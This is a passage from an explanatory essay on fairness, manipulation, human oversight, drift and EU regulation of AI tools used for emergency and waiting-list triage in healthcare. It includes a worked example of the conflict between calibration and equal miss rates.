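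The usual calibration check would not detect the problem, because 24% of the second group really are admitted. Removing race from the data may not help either, because other inputs can also differ between the groups. Patients who rarely see a doctor have fewer recorded medical problems, so a model that uses those records may underestimate their risk. Developers can reduce the problem by predicting outcomes that depend less on discretion, such as death or a dangerous blood result, but these are rarer and do not cover every reason for urgent care.

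### Equal calibration and unequal misses

Researchers can test for a different kind of bias by changing only a patient's stated race or sex and checking whether the model's answer changes. *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025) did this with language models for emergency triage and found differences by sex that were largest within certain racial groups. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) applies the method to models that anyone can download. Such tests can show that a model reacts to the stated race or sex but cannot detect unfair differences in the rest of the record. Ashour and El-Banna found that the evidence on equity in their review consisted of projections, not observed outcomes.

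Even with good records, two reasonable standards of fairness can conflict. In the table, a model rates 1,000 patients from each of two groups as high or low priority. In both groups, half of the patients rated high have an emergency, as do 5% of those rated low, so a given rating indicates the same risk in either group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high | 400 | 100 |
| Emergencies among them | 200 (50%) | 50 (50%) |
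| Rated low | 600 | 900 |
| Emergencies among them | 30 (5%) | 45 (5%) |
| Share of all emergencies missed | 13% | 47% |

The model misses a much larger share of emergencies in group B because emergencies are rarer there and fewer patients stand out as high-risk. To cut the group's miss rate to 13%, the hospital would have to move about 650 more of its low-risk patients into high priority. Only about 11% of group B's high-priority patients would then have an emergency, and those with a 5% risk would go ahead of group A patients with the same risk. The hospital could also equalise the rates by wrongly lowering the priority of patients in group A, but that would help nobody.

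Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a more general version of this conflict in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). If a score is calibrated in two groups, its average among people who have the outcome and its average among people who do not cannot both be equal across the groups, unless prediction is perfect or the groups have the same rate of the outcome.

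When staff use a score to choose between two waiting patients, calibration across groups should take precedence over equal miss rates, because patients at equal risk then get equal priority. A high miss rate in one group is still a reason to look for better information. A quick test that finds the emergencies the score misses in that group can reduce misses without giving anyone priority based on group membership.

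### Symptoms described to a machine

Patients using an app can raise their own priority by changing an answer, much as doctors can raise a transplant candidate's priority by changing the treatment. Someone with indigestion who reports "chest pain" may get an earlier appointment, and unlike using a balloon pump, reporting it costs nothing and carries no medical risk. Srirag and colleagues' result suggests that a language model may be particularly easy to influence this way, because it gives so much weight to the first complaint. Patients could also gain or lose priority by accident, depending on the order in which they mention their symptoms.

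A GP might similarly ask a language model to make a case sound urgent in a referral letter, and software that reads the letters might move the patient up the waiting list. If every doctor did this, the letters would become harder to tell apart and the software would rank patients less accurately. But better wording can also correct an error. A patient who speaks little English may use AI to describe a dangerous symptom properly for the first time, much as a doctor may use an exception to correct a score that is too low.

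The usual measures cannot distinguish manipulation by patients from caution by the triage tool. In one study in the systematic review of primary care, 53% of patients whom a tool had directed to emergency care did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Some may have exaggerated their symptoms, felt better or ignored good advice, or the tool may have been too cautious. A service could learn more by comparing patients' answers with a nurse's findings soon afterwards, and by checking whether certain phrases became more common after people learned that using them led to earlier appointments.

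Emergency departments have some protection against inaccurate answers because nurses measure pulse, blood pressure and oxygen. A remote tool could use patients' answers to decide who needs a prompt check and leave the final ranking until someone has taken those measurements. Penalising patients for inaccurate answers would be a mistake, because frightened people often describe symptoms badly and fear of a penalty would stop some from reporting real ones.

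### When the nurse follows the machine

Letting nurses override a triage model protects patients only if they sometimes do so, and for good reasons. Suppose nurses alone would miss 20 of every 100 critically ill patients, and the model would miss 15. If their errors were unrelated, only three patients would be missed by both, so always using the more urgent of the two ratings would catch 97. If nurses always accepted the model's rating, they would miss 15. In practice the gain would be smaller, because nurses and models rely on many of the same signs and make some of the same mistakes. Using the more urgent rating would also move more patients who could safely wait ahead in the queue.

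A hospital can preserve an independent check by having nurses record their own triage level before they see the model's. This takes time and can be tedious when the two usually agree. A quicker option is to require a second assessment only when the model suggests a less urgent level than the nurse chose. The ESI handbook's ban on lowering a patient's level does not cover TriageGO, because the tool makes its suggestion before the nurse assigns a level. Yet its largest measured effect was to place more patients in the less urgent levels.

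That shift suggests that many nurses followed the tool, but it does not show whether they were right to. Hospitals can find out by tracking outcomes for patients whom the nurse and the tool rated differently. If patients do worse when nurses accept the tool's lower urgency rating, the tool needs changing even if its overall accuracy is high.

Models also drift, becoming less accurate as patients or medical practice change. A model trained when a hospital admitted most people with a certain infection will overestimate admissions once doctors start treating it at home. Regular checks can detect large changes, but changes that affect a small group are difficult to detect. If a model goes from missing 15% of critically ill patients to missing 25%, a department that sees 100 such patients a month will have about ten more missed cases. A group that makes up a tenth of those patients will have about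 one more, which could easily be chance.

Patients have few ways to challenge their rank. Someone in a waiting room can tell a nurse that the pain is getting worse, but someone at home waiting for surgery may not know that software has moved others ahead of them. Telling patients when a model has affected their place, and what information it used, would at least let them correct any errors in it.

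### The law in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act classifies emergency triage as a high-risk use. Its requirements for such systems include managing risks, checking the quality of training data, keeping records and making human oversight possible. It specifically mentions the danger that people will rely too much on a system's output.

These duties do not yet apply. They were due in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. The law took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency triage, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

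The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explains which triage software falls under each of the two routes. The later compliance date applies to tools that qualify as medical devices and need approval from an outside assessor. The earlier date applies to other emergency triage tools, including software that ranks patients without making a clinical assessment. Developers of tools with a more medical function may therefore have longer to comply.

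Simple devices that manufacturers certify themselves generally fall outside the high-risk category, as the lawyer Nils Lölfing explains in Eglovitch (2026), *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*. The draft guidelines would still classify such a device as high-risk if it were intended for emergency triage.

The draft guidelines are less clear about waiting-list software. They do not count ordinary appointment scheduling as emergency triage. But the European Commission's *Essential Services* page classes a system that prioritises scarce home-care hours as high-risk, because it affects access to an essential public service. Software that ranks public patients for surgery is more like the home-care system than appointment scheduling. The guidelines are not binding and have no timetable for adoption, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under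 the EU AI Act*.

Systems already in use before the new dates can be exempt unless their design changes significantly. This could discourage developers from updating a model that has drifted, for fear of triggering the full duties. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. The amending law also makes it easier to process sensitive personal data to detect bias, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A hospital needs data on ethnicity, for example, to compare miss rates between ethnic groups.

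The rules for medical AI may change again before the duties begin. A December 2025 proposal would move most AI requirements for medical devices from the AI Act into device law. The European Parliament was due to vote on the device-law revision in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

In the United States, federal law requires Medicare-participating hospitals with emergency departments to offer a medical screening examination to anyone who comes in seeking care. A low-urgency rating from an AI triage system can therefore lengthen a patient's wait for that examination, but it cannot justify turning the patient away without one.
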